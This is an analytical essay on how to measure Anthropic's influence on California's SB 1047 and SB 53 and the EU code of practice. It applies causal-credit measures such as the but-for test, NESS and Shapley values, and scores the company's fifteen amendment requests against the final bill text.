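# How Much Credit One AI Developer Deserves for AI Legislation

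## The bills, Anthropic's part in them, and what influence means

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and sells access to them under the name Claude. Since 2024 it has lobbied on proposed laws to govern these models, including two California bills by state senator Scott Wiener. In 2024 Anthropic asked for a long list of changes to the first, Senate Bill 1047. Legislators made many of them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 the company endorsed the second, SB 53, and Newsom signed it. In Europe, Anthropic took part in drafting a code of practice for these models and then agreed to sign it.

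Anthropic's supporters credit it with making AI safety laws possible, while its critics accuse it of weakening them. Both assume that the company changed something. The order of events doesn't establish that, because dozens of other organisations were pressing the same legislators in the same months, some for the same amendments.

### How a bill becomes law in California

A California bill has an author, the legislator who introduces it and negotiates over its text. It may also have sponsors, outside organisations that promote the bill and often help write it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047. A bill goes first to policy committees, which can demand changes, and then to a vote of the full house. The second house repeats the process, and if it amends the text, the first house must vote on the new version.

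Each house has an appropriations committee that examines what bills would cost the state after they leave the policy committees and before they reach the floor. Roughly 80% of bills go before these committees, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*. In the Assembly, a bill with a fiscal impact of $150,000 or more goes onto the "suspense file", a holding list that the committee clears in a single day. Sabalow reports in *California Lawmakers Quietly Sideline Bills in Secretive Suspense Process* that a quarter to a third of the bills on such a list usually die there. For most of them, only lobbyists, lawmakers, a few staff members and the governor's policy team know exactly why. Chris Micheli, a lobbyist, told CalMatters (2025) that the committee's chair has the most say over which bills survive.

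SB 1047 was one of 315 bills on the Assembly's file on August 15, 2024, according to the chair, Buffy Wicks, in CalMatters' transcript of the *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). The official results, in the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File* (2024), list the bill only as "Do pass as amended." They do not describe the amendments or name anyone who asked for them. The most important changes to the bill were made at this stage, which makes it hard to trace who influenced them.

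Lobbying does leave one formal trace. Organisations send letters to the committees, and committee staff list their positions at the end of the bill analysis. Besides support and opposition, there are two conditional positions, "oppose unless amended" and "support if amended". "Support if amended" means the organisation does not support the bill now but would if legislators made the changes it names. These lists are rough evidence because they can be incomplete. Under one California Senate committee's rules, letters that arrive less than seven business days before a hearing may be left out of the analysis. The lists also don't show how hard each organisation lobbied.

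The analysis of SB 1047 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), dated June 18, lists 39 supporters, 19 opponents and four organisations with conditional positions. Anthropic is not among them. The supporters were mostly AI safety groups and small technology firms, along with the state council of the SEIU, a large trade union. The opponents were mostly trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber argued that the bill regulated a technology instead of its risky uses and would make developers responsible for what other people did with their models. ABC News reported in *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies* that Meta and Google also opposed the bill.

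A bill that passes both houses goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. In 2024 the deadline was September 30, according to CalChamber (2024). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house (54 of 80 members in the Assembly), so the governor usually makes the final decision on a contested bill.

### Three episodes

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, and to write and follow a "safety and security protocol", meaning a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. It passed its early votes easily. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* records votes of 32-1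 in the full Senate on May 21, 8-0 in the Assembly's privacy committee on June 18 and 9-1 in its Judiciary Committee on July 2.

On July 23, three weeks after that last vote, Anthropic (2024) sent Wicks a seven-page letter headed "Support if amended". The company would not support the bill as it stood, but committed to supporting it if legislators made all of its amendments. If they made only some, the company wrote, it "may or may not" support the bill. Its main request was to cut back pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or orders against a developer for poor safety practice before any harm has occurred.

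Wicks's committee passed the bill with amendments on August 15, 23 days after the letter. KQED reported that one amendment removed the attorney general's power to sue companies for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe but kept the power to seek court orders. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei placed the new text "halfway" between the original bill and Anthropic's version. He wrote that its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. He assessed the bill favourably but did not give the formal support that Anthropic had held out in its July letter.

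In the final votes, the Assembly passed the bill 49-15 and the Senate, which had to accept the amended text, then approved it 29-9, according to two releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

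The following year's bill, SB 53, was lighter. It required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, issue transparency reports on new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protected whistleblowers. Wiener's office, in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, presented the bill as enacting the recommendations of a group of AI policy experts that Newsom had convened. On August 29, 2025, the Assembly Appropriations Committee narrowed it further, striking a requirement for third-party audits and raising the threshold for a covered developer from $100 million to $500 million (*Preliminary Results*, 2025). Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. The legislature passed SB 53 that month, and Newsom signed it on September 29, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047.

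The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which may sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code over several drafts, taking comments from companies and civil society groups. On July 21, 2025, Anthropic announced that it intended to sign, and described the safety frameworks that the code requires as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. A company has reasons to present itself as the model for a law, and Anthropic's policy was not the only possible model. Anthropic itself wrote in its July 2024 letter that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Magic, had adopted similar policies.

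### Passage, content and whether the change was good

A lobby can influence a bill's passage (whether it becomes law) or its content (what it says). A company may have a lot of one kind of influence and none of the other. Even if Anthropic had caused every August amendment to SB 1047, and so had a large influence on its content, it would have had no effect on California law in 2024, because the governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic announced its endorsement of SB 53 ten days after the appropriations committee had narrowed the bill, so the announcement cannot have caused those amendments, though it could have affected the floor votes or the governor's decision. Showing that Anthropic shaped the text would require evidence that it influenced the bill earlier and by other means.

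But a bill's content affects its chances of passing. Wiener told KQED that he had accepted the August 2024 changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and with Newsom. Anthropic had argued in July that a bill pared down to its "safety core" could attract wider support. If they were right, a lobby that gets part of a bill removed may also help it pass. SB 1047 is poor evidence either way. The amended bill won eight more Assembly votes than the 41 it needed, but nobody knows how the July text would have done, and the amendments did not win over the governor.

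Whether a change was good is a separate question from how much Anthropic had to do with it. Anthropic argued against pre-harm enforcement because it considered AI safety too young a field to have settled best practices, so a state agency might write the wrong ones into law. Someone who expects companies to neglect safety until the state can punish them for it will think the same amendment removed the bill's main protection. That person and Anthropic could agree completely about how much the company changed and still disagree about whether it deserves credit or blame. Most public argument about the company treats these as one question, but evidence of how much Anthropic changed doesn't help show whether the change was good.

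### Counterfactual influence and how to measure it

Anthropic's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the company not lobbied. Comparing SB 1047 before and after Anthropic's letter does not measure this, because the bill was already changing. In June the privacy committee had rewritten large parts of it, making third-party audits mandatory from 2028 and abolishing an exemption for models that their developers certified as harmless. Wiener had also promised to restructure the enforcement provisions with the Judiciary Committee, five weeks before Anthropic asked for them to change. The right baseline is therefore the bill as it would have been amended without the letter, but it is unclear from the committee's analysis whether Wiener meant to loosen or tighten those provisions.

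Lobbying can also have an effect when a bill doesn't change. Political scientists call one group's efforts to offset another's "counteractive lobbying." If Amodei's letter kept the support of a few legislators whom the trade associations had nearly won over, it mattered, even though the bill's text and outcome would look no different. A company can also influence legislation before a bill exists. SB 1047's safety protocols resembled plans that Anthropic and its competitors had already adopted, and a legislator who copies a company's practice may never have heard from its lobbyists. This influence falls outside a definition based on lobbying, but a full account of what the company changed should include it, especially for the EU code, where it matters most.

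*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008), the standard guide by the political scientist Andreas Dür, distinguishes three methods. Process tracing follows a single case step by step, from what a group wanted, through its contacts with decision-makers and their responses, to the result, and checks rival explanations. It tends to underestimate influence, because when talks took place behind closed doors, a researcher may take the lack of proof for a lack of influence. Attributed influence is what participants or observers report when asked who mattered. This method is simple and in principle covers every channel of influence, but it measures perceptions, and lobbyists have reasons both to boast to their members and to play down their success so as not to provoke opponents. Preference attainment compares the outcome with what each group wanted. It can detect influence that nobody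 saw, but it tends to overestimate influence because it also counts coincidence. Because the first and third methods err in opposite directions, Dür recommends combining methods, but warns that this won't solve every problem. Combining them takes more work per case, and there is no rule for what to conclude when they disagree.

All three methods can be applied to Anthropic's case. Preference attainment is unusually easy to score because few lobbies publish their demands in as much detail as the July letter. The evidence for attributed influence includes Wiener's statement, in Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*, that he had accepted a number of Anthropic's amendments, though not all of them. Wiener was then trying to get a contested bill through the Assembly, so he had good reason to advertise that he had met a leading developer's concerns. He also told KQED that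 safety groups, academics and startups had shaped the changes. Process tracing can use the dated letters and votes, but the record has a gap for the time the bill was on the suspense file.

Dür points out that researchers can usually observe only a group's stated position, which may differ for strategic reasons from what it really wanted. The July letter was an opening bid in a negotiation, and a company that expects to get half of what it asks for has good reason to ask for more. When Amodei called the amended bill "halfway" to Anthropic's version, he was comparing it with that opening bid.

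## Dividing credit among many lobbies: the theory

Even a complete record of every meeting and draft of SB 1047 would not settle how to divide credit among lobbies, because legislators may have needed to hear from only a few of the lobbies that wanted a given change. Lawyers, philosophers and game theorists have worked on such problems for decades, mostly using fires, poisonings and elections as examples. Their measures can give very different answers for the same facts.

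### The but-for test

Counterfactual influence is the but-for test applied to lobbying. Under this test, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Courts use the test to decide whether a defendant's negligence caused an injury. They imagine that the defendant had behaved properly, change nothing else, and ask whether the injury would probably have been avoided (Robertson 2009).

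The but-for test fails when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed, so removing any one changes nothing. Suppose a committee will adopt an amendment if at least two of three lobbies, X, Y and Z, ask for it, and all three ask. If X had stayed silent, Y and Z would have been enough, so X's but-for effect is zero, and the same is true of Y and Z. But if all three had stayed silent, the committee would not have adopted the amendment, so the test assigns no credit to any lobby for an outcome they jointly caused.

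The but-for test can also assign too much credit. If the committee had insisted on hearing from all three lobbies, each could truthfully say the amendment would have failed without it. Each could then claim full credit for the amendment, and the claims would add up to 300 percent.

The UK Supreme Court dealt with large-scale overdetermination in *The Financial Conduct Authority (Appellant) v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), a case about insurance for business losses from the COVID-19 pandemic. Some policies covered losses that resulted from cases of a disease within a set distance of the business, typically 25 miles. The insurers argued that these local cases had made no difference, because the government had restricted businesses in response to all the cases in the country. The court disagreed and held that every case was an equally effective cause of the restrictions, even though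 no single case was necessary or sufficient for them. The insurers also argued that the cases outside the area were the dominant cause because there were so many more of them, but the court called that kind of weighing unworkable and unreasonable.

A lobby that wrote one of dozens of similar letters is in much the same position as one local case. But the court only had to decide whether the losses were covered, while working out how much credit a lobby deserves also requires a number.

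### The NESS test

Legal scholars' standard repair for the but-for test is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually occurred and that was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. The main statement of the test is in Richard Wright's *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Wright was building on the philosopher J. L. Mackie and on the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, who had a nearly identical test. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, defend this "weak" necessity against the strong necessity in the but-for test. A cause has to be necessary only within one sufficient set, even if other sufficient sets were also present.

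In the three-lobby example, the requests from X and Y form a sufficient set, but Y's request alone would not have been enough. X is therefore a cause of the amendment, and by the same reasoning, so are Y and Z.

The difficulty is the word "sufficient". In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern illustrates it with a murder that Wright also discussed. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoned tea and Pamela's drinking it still look like a sufficient set of conditions for her death, which would make Claire a cause of it even though David killed her. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that this doesn't make the set any more sufficient, because Pamela dies either way.

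The same thing can happen in lobbying. Suppose the committee's chair hears from X and Y on Monday and settles on the amendment, and Z's letter arrives on Tuesday. Z's letter and Y's request look like a sufficient set, but Z's letter had no effect on the decision. Someone reading the committee's list of letters would see three lobbies asking for the same thing, and could tell only from the dates that Z's letter came too late.

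*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) makes the test more precise by defining sufficiency in terms of structural equations, which state how each event depends on others. Someone still has to choose the equations. Halpern, whose own definition also relies on them, sees this as an advantage because people who disagree about a cause then have to argue about how the world works. In a dispute over lobbying, they would have to argue about whether two requests were enough for the committee.

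### Degree of responsibility

The NESS test gives only a yes or no answer. If thirty lobbies ask for a law and two would have been enough, each of the thirty is as much a cause as each lobby in the example with three. Hana Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* proposes a measure that accounts for how many lobbies there are. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone.

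The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result by switching, so N is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. By the same reasoning, each of the 49 Assembly members who voted for SB 1047 in August 2024 has a degree of 1/9, because the bill had eight votes to spare.

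In the example of the three lobbies, one other lobby would have to fall silent before X's request became decisive, so N is 1 and X's degree of responsibility is 1/2. With thirty lobbies it would be 1/29. The degree measures how close a lobby came to being pivotal, meaning that a change in its position alone would have changed the outcome. The degrees are not shares of a whole, because those of the three lobbies add up to one and a half.

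Halpern calls this "admittedly a naive definition" and discusses several alternatives, such as halving responsibility with each further change needed. One problem is that the measure can ignore size. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both back the winner. If the large voter can split the block, the small voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because one change, an even split of the 1,000, would make the single vote decisive. If the large voter must cast the block as a whole, the small voter has no responsibility. Likewise, the responsibility assigned to a company with one lobbyist could depend on whether a trade association with hundreds of members is described as a single block or as a group that can split.

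*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) illustrates another problem with a three-player example. Players 1 and 3 are together responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. Each player gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. A measure that took every group into account would give player 3 more.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value does this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation. Imagine that the actors join an effort one at a time, in random order, and that each gets credit for whatever changes at the moment of joining. An actor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For actor i among n actors, the formula is:

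φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every group T that does not include i. Here |T| is the number of actors in T, and v(T) is the outcome if only the members of T act. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of T come before i, and the second is what i adds to the outcome by joining T.

If at least two of three lobbies, X, Y and Z, must ask for an amendment to get it, X makes a difference only when exactly one other lobby has already joined. That lobby can be Y or Z, and each case has a weight of 1! × 1!/3!, or 1/6. X's Shapley value is therefore 1/3. Y and Z have the same value, so the three values add up to one amendment.

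The measure becomes more interesting when the actors have different roles. Suppose a bill passes if its author, S, pushes it and at least one of two backers supports it. The backers are a company, A, and a coalition of other organisations, B. All three act, and the bill passes. There are six orders in which they could have joined:

| Order of joining | Who turns failure into passage |
| --- | --- |
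| S, A, B | A |
| S, B, A | B |
| A, S, B | S |
| A, B, S | S |
| B, S, A | S |
| B, A, S | S |

The author is decisive in four of the six orders and each backer in one, so S gets 2/3, A gets 1/6 and B gets 1/6. On the but-for test, A's effect is zero, because B was there and would have been enough. If B had not been there, A's but-for effect would have been 1, and A and S would have had Shapley values of 1/2 each. The measures compare as follows:

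| Measure | X, Y and Z (each) | S | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| But-for effect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NESS | a cause | a cause | a cause | a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The case for the Shapley value is that it is provably the only rule for dividing credit with four properties: the shares add up to the total; actors who contribute equally get equal shares; an actor who never adds anything gets nothing; and when two separate results are combined, an actor's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts.

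But the answer depends on who counts as one actor. Suppose coalition B consists of three organisations. If any one of them could have replaced company A, there are four possible backers, and A's share drops from 1/6 to 1/20. If the three were effective only when they all acted together, A's share rises to 3/10. The mathematics does not determine whether to count a coalition as one actor or several. SB 1047 had three official sponsors and dozens of supporting organisations, so this choice could change Anthropic's share severalfold.

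The formula also needs a great deal of information. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, the philosophers Côté and Steuwer (2022) use the example of two farmers moving a rock that neither can lift alone. The farmer who arrives first adds nothing and the one who arrives second adds everything, but their Shapley values are equal, which seems right. The calculation works because everyone knows that moving the rock takes exactly two people. Political and social change often has a tipping point, and nobody knows beforehand where it is. Côté and Steuwer conclude that the Shapley value is correct in principle for such cases, but that people rarely know what each hypothetical group of contributors would have achieved.

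Legislation is partly an exception because the number of votes a bill needs is public, although the number of lobbies a committee chair or a governor needs to hear from is not. In the example of S, A and B, there are eight possible groups, counting the empty one, and we can observe the result for only one of them. The but-for test also requires the result for the group without A, while the Shapley value requires the results for all eight. The June 2024 committee analysis of SB 1047 listed 62 organisations, and adding Anthropic would make about nine quintillion possible groups.

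### Effects in expectation

The examples so far have used a known rule, such as "two of three". When lobbies decide whether to write a letter, they don't know the rule or what the others will do. A lobby's expected effect is the probability of the outcome if it acts minus the probability if it doesn't.

In the three-lobby example, suppose X thinks that Y and Z are each 90% likely to ask, independently of each other. If X asks, the amendment passes unless both of the others stay silent, so it has a 99% chance. If X stays silent, both of the others must ask, so the chance is 81%. X's request raises the chance of passage by 18 percentage points. If X had thought the others were each only 50% likely to ask, the chances would have been 75% and 25%, and its request would have added 50 points. In either case, if all three lobbies ask, X will turn out not to have been pivotal. An actor's expected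 effect can therefore be large even when its but-for effect in hindsight is zero.

Chockler and Halpern build uncertainty into their measure similarly, by defining an actor's degree of blame as the actor's expected degree of responsibility, given some set of beliefs. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern adds that the degree of blame depends on whose beliefs are used and when they were held. Someone considering an action should use the beliefs held beforehand, and someone judging what happened should use what is known now. A court may instead use what the person ought to have known.

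In the example of the bill, A's effect was zero because the rule guaranteed that B's backing would be enough. With a real bill, nobody knows whether one lobby's backing would have been enough, even years later. A researcher who thinks the bill would have had a 30% chance of failing with only B behind it should put A's effect at 30 percentage points. Any figure for Anthropic's effect on SB 53 has to be a probability of this kind.

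A Shapley value of 1/6 for company A means that A is decisive in a sixth of the orders, not that A raised the bill's chances by a sixth. The value's first political use encouraged people to read it as a probability. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used it to measure how much power the rules of a legislature give each member before any particular vote. But *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* (Kurz and Napel, 2018) shows that it equals a member's chance of being pivotal if and only if votes are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any pattern of yes and no votes depends on how many there are of each and not on who casts them. Lobbies don't meet this condition, since the California Chamber of Commerce was always more likely to oppose an AI safety bill than the Center for AI Safety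 Action Fund was.

### The dispute over which measure to use

People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, have argued about these measures because they want to know what their donations achieve. Nuño Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* for replacing but-for effects with Shapley values. One of his examples is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently at about the same time. Each has a but-for effect of zero, since the other would have invented it anyway, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. The same reasoning applies to harm. If ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model and the first copy does all the damage, none of them made a difference on the but-for test, but the Shapley value gives each a tenth of the blame. A critic of the AI industry could divide the blame the same way among ten companies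 that each had enough influence to get a safety rule removed.

Sempere also argues that but-for reasoning leads to bad decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. But-for reasoning credits each of them with all 15 units of the joint project, so both prefer it, even though the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. Shapley values would credit each with only 7.5 units of the joint project, so both would choose the separate projects.

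But this works only while Alice and Bob are both still deciding. Once Bob has irrevocably paid for half of the joint project, Alice can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by doing something else. If she still counts only half of the joint project as hers, she'll choose the option that does less good. Sempere's supporters can answer that Bob is no longer a player, since his money is now a fixed part of the situation. That gives the right decision, but only because the Shapley value always equals the but-for effect when just one actor has a choice left.

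The debate continued in the comments on a later post, *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, whose author had called the Shapley value indisputably correct for cases of cooperation. In the post's example, three teams try to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, far below the 87.5% chance that at least one team succeeds, so the author thought that but-for reasoning undervalued the teams. A commenter replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. All three teams could turn out to have made no difference and still have been right to try.

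The commenter then added costs, supposing that a vaccine is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. One team or two teams produce an expected net gain of 2, but three produce only 1, because the third adds 1 unit of expected benefit at a cost of 2. With three possible teams, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If teams go ahead whenever their Shapley value is positive, all three will, and the result is worse than with two. The author eventually agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool, but complained that advice to "just model counterfactuals better" is little help when everyone is trying to predict what everyone else will do.

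The critics seem right about decisions. A company choosing whether to lobby, or a donor choosing whether to fund a lobby, needs to know what will change as a result, which is the expected but-for effect. Sempere's examples show that people who share a goal should plan together instead of each maximising their own effect, but such a group can do that by comparing total results.

Dividing praise or a prize among the organisations that got a law passed is a different task. But-for effects are useless for it because they can add up to nothing or to several times the total. The Shapley value is designed for this task, provided that people agree on who the actors were and what each combination of them could have achieved. The NESS test is enough to establish whether a company was among the causes at all, and the degree of responsibility adds how close it came to being decisive.

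The usual claims about Anthropic are but-for claims. Saying that the company made a safety law possible means that the law would not exist without it, and saying that it weakened a bill means that the bill would otherwise have been stronger. A Shapley value can't support either claim, because it could give Anthropic a sixth of the credit for a law that would have passed in exactly the same form without the company.

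### Lobbies that react to one another

The examples above treat each lobby's behaviour as fixed. In practice lobbies react to each other, and this can reverse the answer. Suppose coalition B stays out because company A is already backing the bill. If A had stayed out, B would have backed it and the bill would have passed anyway, so A's but-for effect is zero. But A looks indispensable, because only S and A appear in the record.

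Sempere gives a similar example involving charities. One charity spends $1 million on bed nets, so a government department that would otherwise have spent $500,000 on them spends nothing. If the department has no other use for its money, the charity's but-for effect is $500,000. The Shapley values are $750,000 for the charity and $250,000 for the department, which gets credit for having been ready to act. This might seem odd to someone dividing credit for a law, since organisations that did nothing would get a share.

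Other people's reactions can also increase a lobby's effect. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's commitment brings in a second donor who would otherwise have spent the money on something half as useful, so the charity's but-for effect is larger than its own spending. A company's endorsement could work this way if it persuaded other companies to drop their opposition. It could also provoke opponents to lobby harder, which would reduce its effect.

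Opponents complicate the calculation further. Suppose that author S can pass a bill alone, that an opponent, O, can stop it, and that company A's support is enough to cancel out O. All three act and the bill passes. A's but-for effect is now 1, because O would have stopped the bill without A. The Shapley values are 5/6 for S, 1/3 for A and −1/6 for O. This is the counteractive lobbying that leaves no mark on a bill's text. But if O got involved only because A did, the bill would have passed without A, and A's effect is zero again. A list of the bill's supporters and opponents would be the same in both cases.

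### What "no lobbying" means

Every measure compares what a lobby did with one of several possible alternatives. In Chockler and Halpern's model, the alternative to voting for the winner is voting for the rival. Halpern notes that a model can also let voters abstain. If one of the winner's supporters in a 6–5 election switches sides, the rival wins, whereas if one abstains, the vote is tied.

A company that supports a bill could instead have stayed silent or opposed it. Suppose a bill has a 40% chance of passing if a large AI developer opposes it, 50% if the developer says nothing and 60% if the developer supports it. Support then raises the chance by 10 percentage points compared with silence and 20 compared with opposition. Counterfactual influence is measured against silence. Anthropic's supporters may be measuring against opposition instead, because Meta and Google opposed SB 1047 and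 a third large developer could easily have joined them.

Critics may also compare Anthropic's "Support if amended" letter with full support, if they think the company should have supported SB 1047 as it stood in July 2024. The letter will then look harmful even if it did more for the bill than silence would have. This comparison resembles the legal version of the but-for test, in which the court imagines the defendant behaving properly. Courts define proper behaviour by a standard of reasonable care, but there is no agreed standard for how an AI company ought to lobby. With this baseline, the company's measured influence therefore depends partly on what the critic thinks its duties were.

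Sempere's definition of but-for impact uses a more drastic baseline, the world without the agent. Without Anthropic, there would have been no Claude and no Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 for lawmakers to borrow from. Its staff would have worked elsewhere, and its competitors might have written similar policies later, or different ones, or none. This comparison includes much more of the company's possible influence than its lobbying alone, but so much else would be different that any estimate would be mostly guesswork.

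## Comparing what Anthropic asked for with what SB 1047 became

A researcher can measure preference attainment for SB 1047 by comparing the requests in Anthropic's July 2024 letter with the amendments legislators adopted in August. Anthropic asked for six main changes and nine that it called minor. In the two published scores of how much it got, Amodei called the result "halfway", while Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, counted five requests met, three partly met and one unmet, or 6.5 out of 9 (72%).

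### How to score a match

The simplest method is to score each request as met (1), partly met (½) or unmet (0) and average the scores. This is easy to check, but it treats every request as equally important, and someone has to decide what counts as one request.

The alternative is to place the original text, the request and the outcome on a scale and work out how much of the distance the outcome covers:

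share covered = (outcome − original) / (request − original)

Anthropic wanted developers to have 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours. A nine-day deadline would have given Anthropic six of the twelve extra days it wanted, or half, but legislators kept 72 hours, so the share is zero. Few of the other requests can be measured in units like days, and nobody can say how much abolishing a state office should count. Amodei's "halfway" is a judgment about this kind of share for the bill as a whole.

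The formula also assumes that the original text is the fallback, the outcome if the lobbying had failed. Suppose we rate the strictness of the law from 0 (no law) to 10 (the July bill), and Anthropic's proposal is a 4. An outcome halfway between the two is a 7, which gains Anthropic three of the six points it wanted. But the appropriations committee kills many bills. If the July version would have died there, the fallback is 0, which is four points from Anthropic's position, and the amended bill is only one point closer. And if Wiener would have amended the bill to a 7 without hearing from Anthropic, the company's lobbying gained it nothing, even though the outcome matches its requests just as well.

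The real fallback is hard to identify because the bill kept changing. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists versions dated June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22. Anthropic was responding to the July 3 version. The June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) describes an earlier version, which apparently differed. For example, Anthropic objected to new powers for the state's Labor Commissioner, whom the analysis does not mention in its summary of the bill.

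### The fifteen requests

Nathan Calvin summarised the amendments for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. A sponsor wants its concessions to look reasonable, so the summary is worth checking against the text that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). That text also includes the amendments of August 22, the day after Amodei's letter.

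The Frontier Model Division was a planned state office that would have issued safety guidance and overseen auditors. The "customer checks" would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and the bill needed a rule for when a fine-tuned model counted as a new one with a new responsible developer.

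| What Anthropic asked for | What legislators did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Main requests** | | |
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or unimplemented safety protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Limited developers' civil penalties largely to violations causing harm or imminent risk, but let the attorney general seek court orders for any violation | Partly met |
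| Make the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in whether it took "reasonable care" | Added this factor and three related ones | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the thresholds for covered models | Abolished the division, but gave the agency several of its powers and kept a supervising board | Partly met |
| Drop the rule requiring uniform prices for computing power and model access | Dropped it | Met |
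| Drop the customer checks | Kept them | Unmet |
| Protect only whistleblowing about false statements or breaches of the protocol | Kept broader protection | Unmet |
| **Minor requests** | | |
| Expect less precise and reproducible testing plans | Required details of specific tests before release instead of before training, but still wanted outsiders to be able to replicate them | Partly met |
| Fix wording that might prevent outside testing of a new model | Exempted "reasonable evaluation" from the rules on use | Met |
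| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Removed the perjury penalty | Met |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete its catch-all clause | Kept the catch-all clause and left such operations in the definition | Unmet |
| Have developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the division | Required publication, and a redacted copy for the attorney general | Met |
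| Remove whistleblower rules for contractors and subcontractors | Lightened the rules | Partly met |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Set a threshold of $10 million | Partly met |
| Replace deletion of a model, as a legal remedy, with secure storage | Stopped naming deletion as a remedy, but did not add secure storage | Partly met |
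| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept 72 hours | Unmet |

That makes five requests met, six partly met and four unmet, a score of 8 out of 15, or 53%.

Several of these codes are debatable, most importantly the first. Anthropic's proposal would still have let the state act against a company that never published a protocol or lied about it, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could ask a court to order such a company to comply, but could not seek the bill's main civil penalty unless the violation caused harm or an imminent risk. Legislators therefore limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked, but limited court orders less, and the code "partly met" averages these two results. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) credited Anthropic with suggesting the change on penalties.

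The committee's June summary describes nearly the reverse arrangement, with court orders available only in response to harm or an imminent risk and no such limit mentioned for civil penalties. Wiener had promised further changes to enforcement, so Anthropic may have read a different version in July. If it read this one, the August amendments expanded the use of court orders before harm occurs and restricted the use of civil penalties. Calvin said the change to court orders simplified the bill and brought it closer to existing California law, under which courts grant such orders only against a threat of irreparable injury.

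Anthropic's request about the Frontier Model Division also had a mixed result. Anthropic wanted the existing Government Operations Agency to be able to raise the computing threshold so that the bill would cover fewer models over time. The final text required the agency to "update" the threshold every year, which could also mean lowering it, although models costing less than $100 million to train would have stayed exempt. The agency would also have taken over safety guidance and the rules for auditors.

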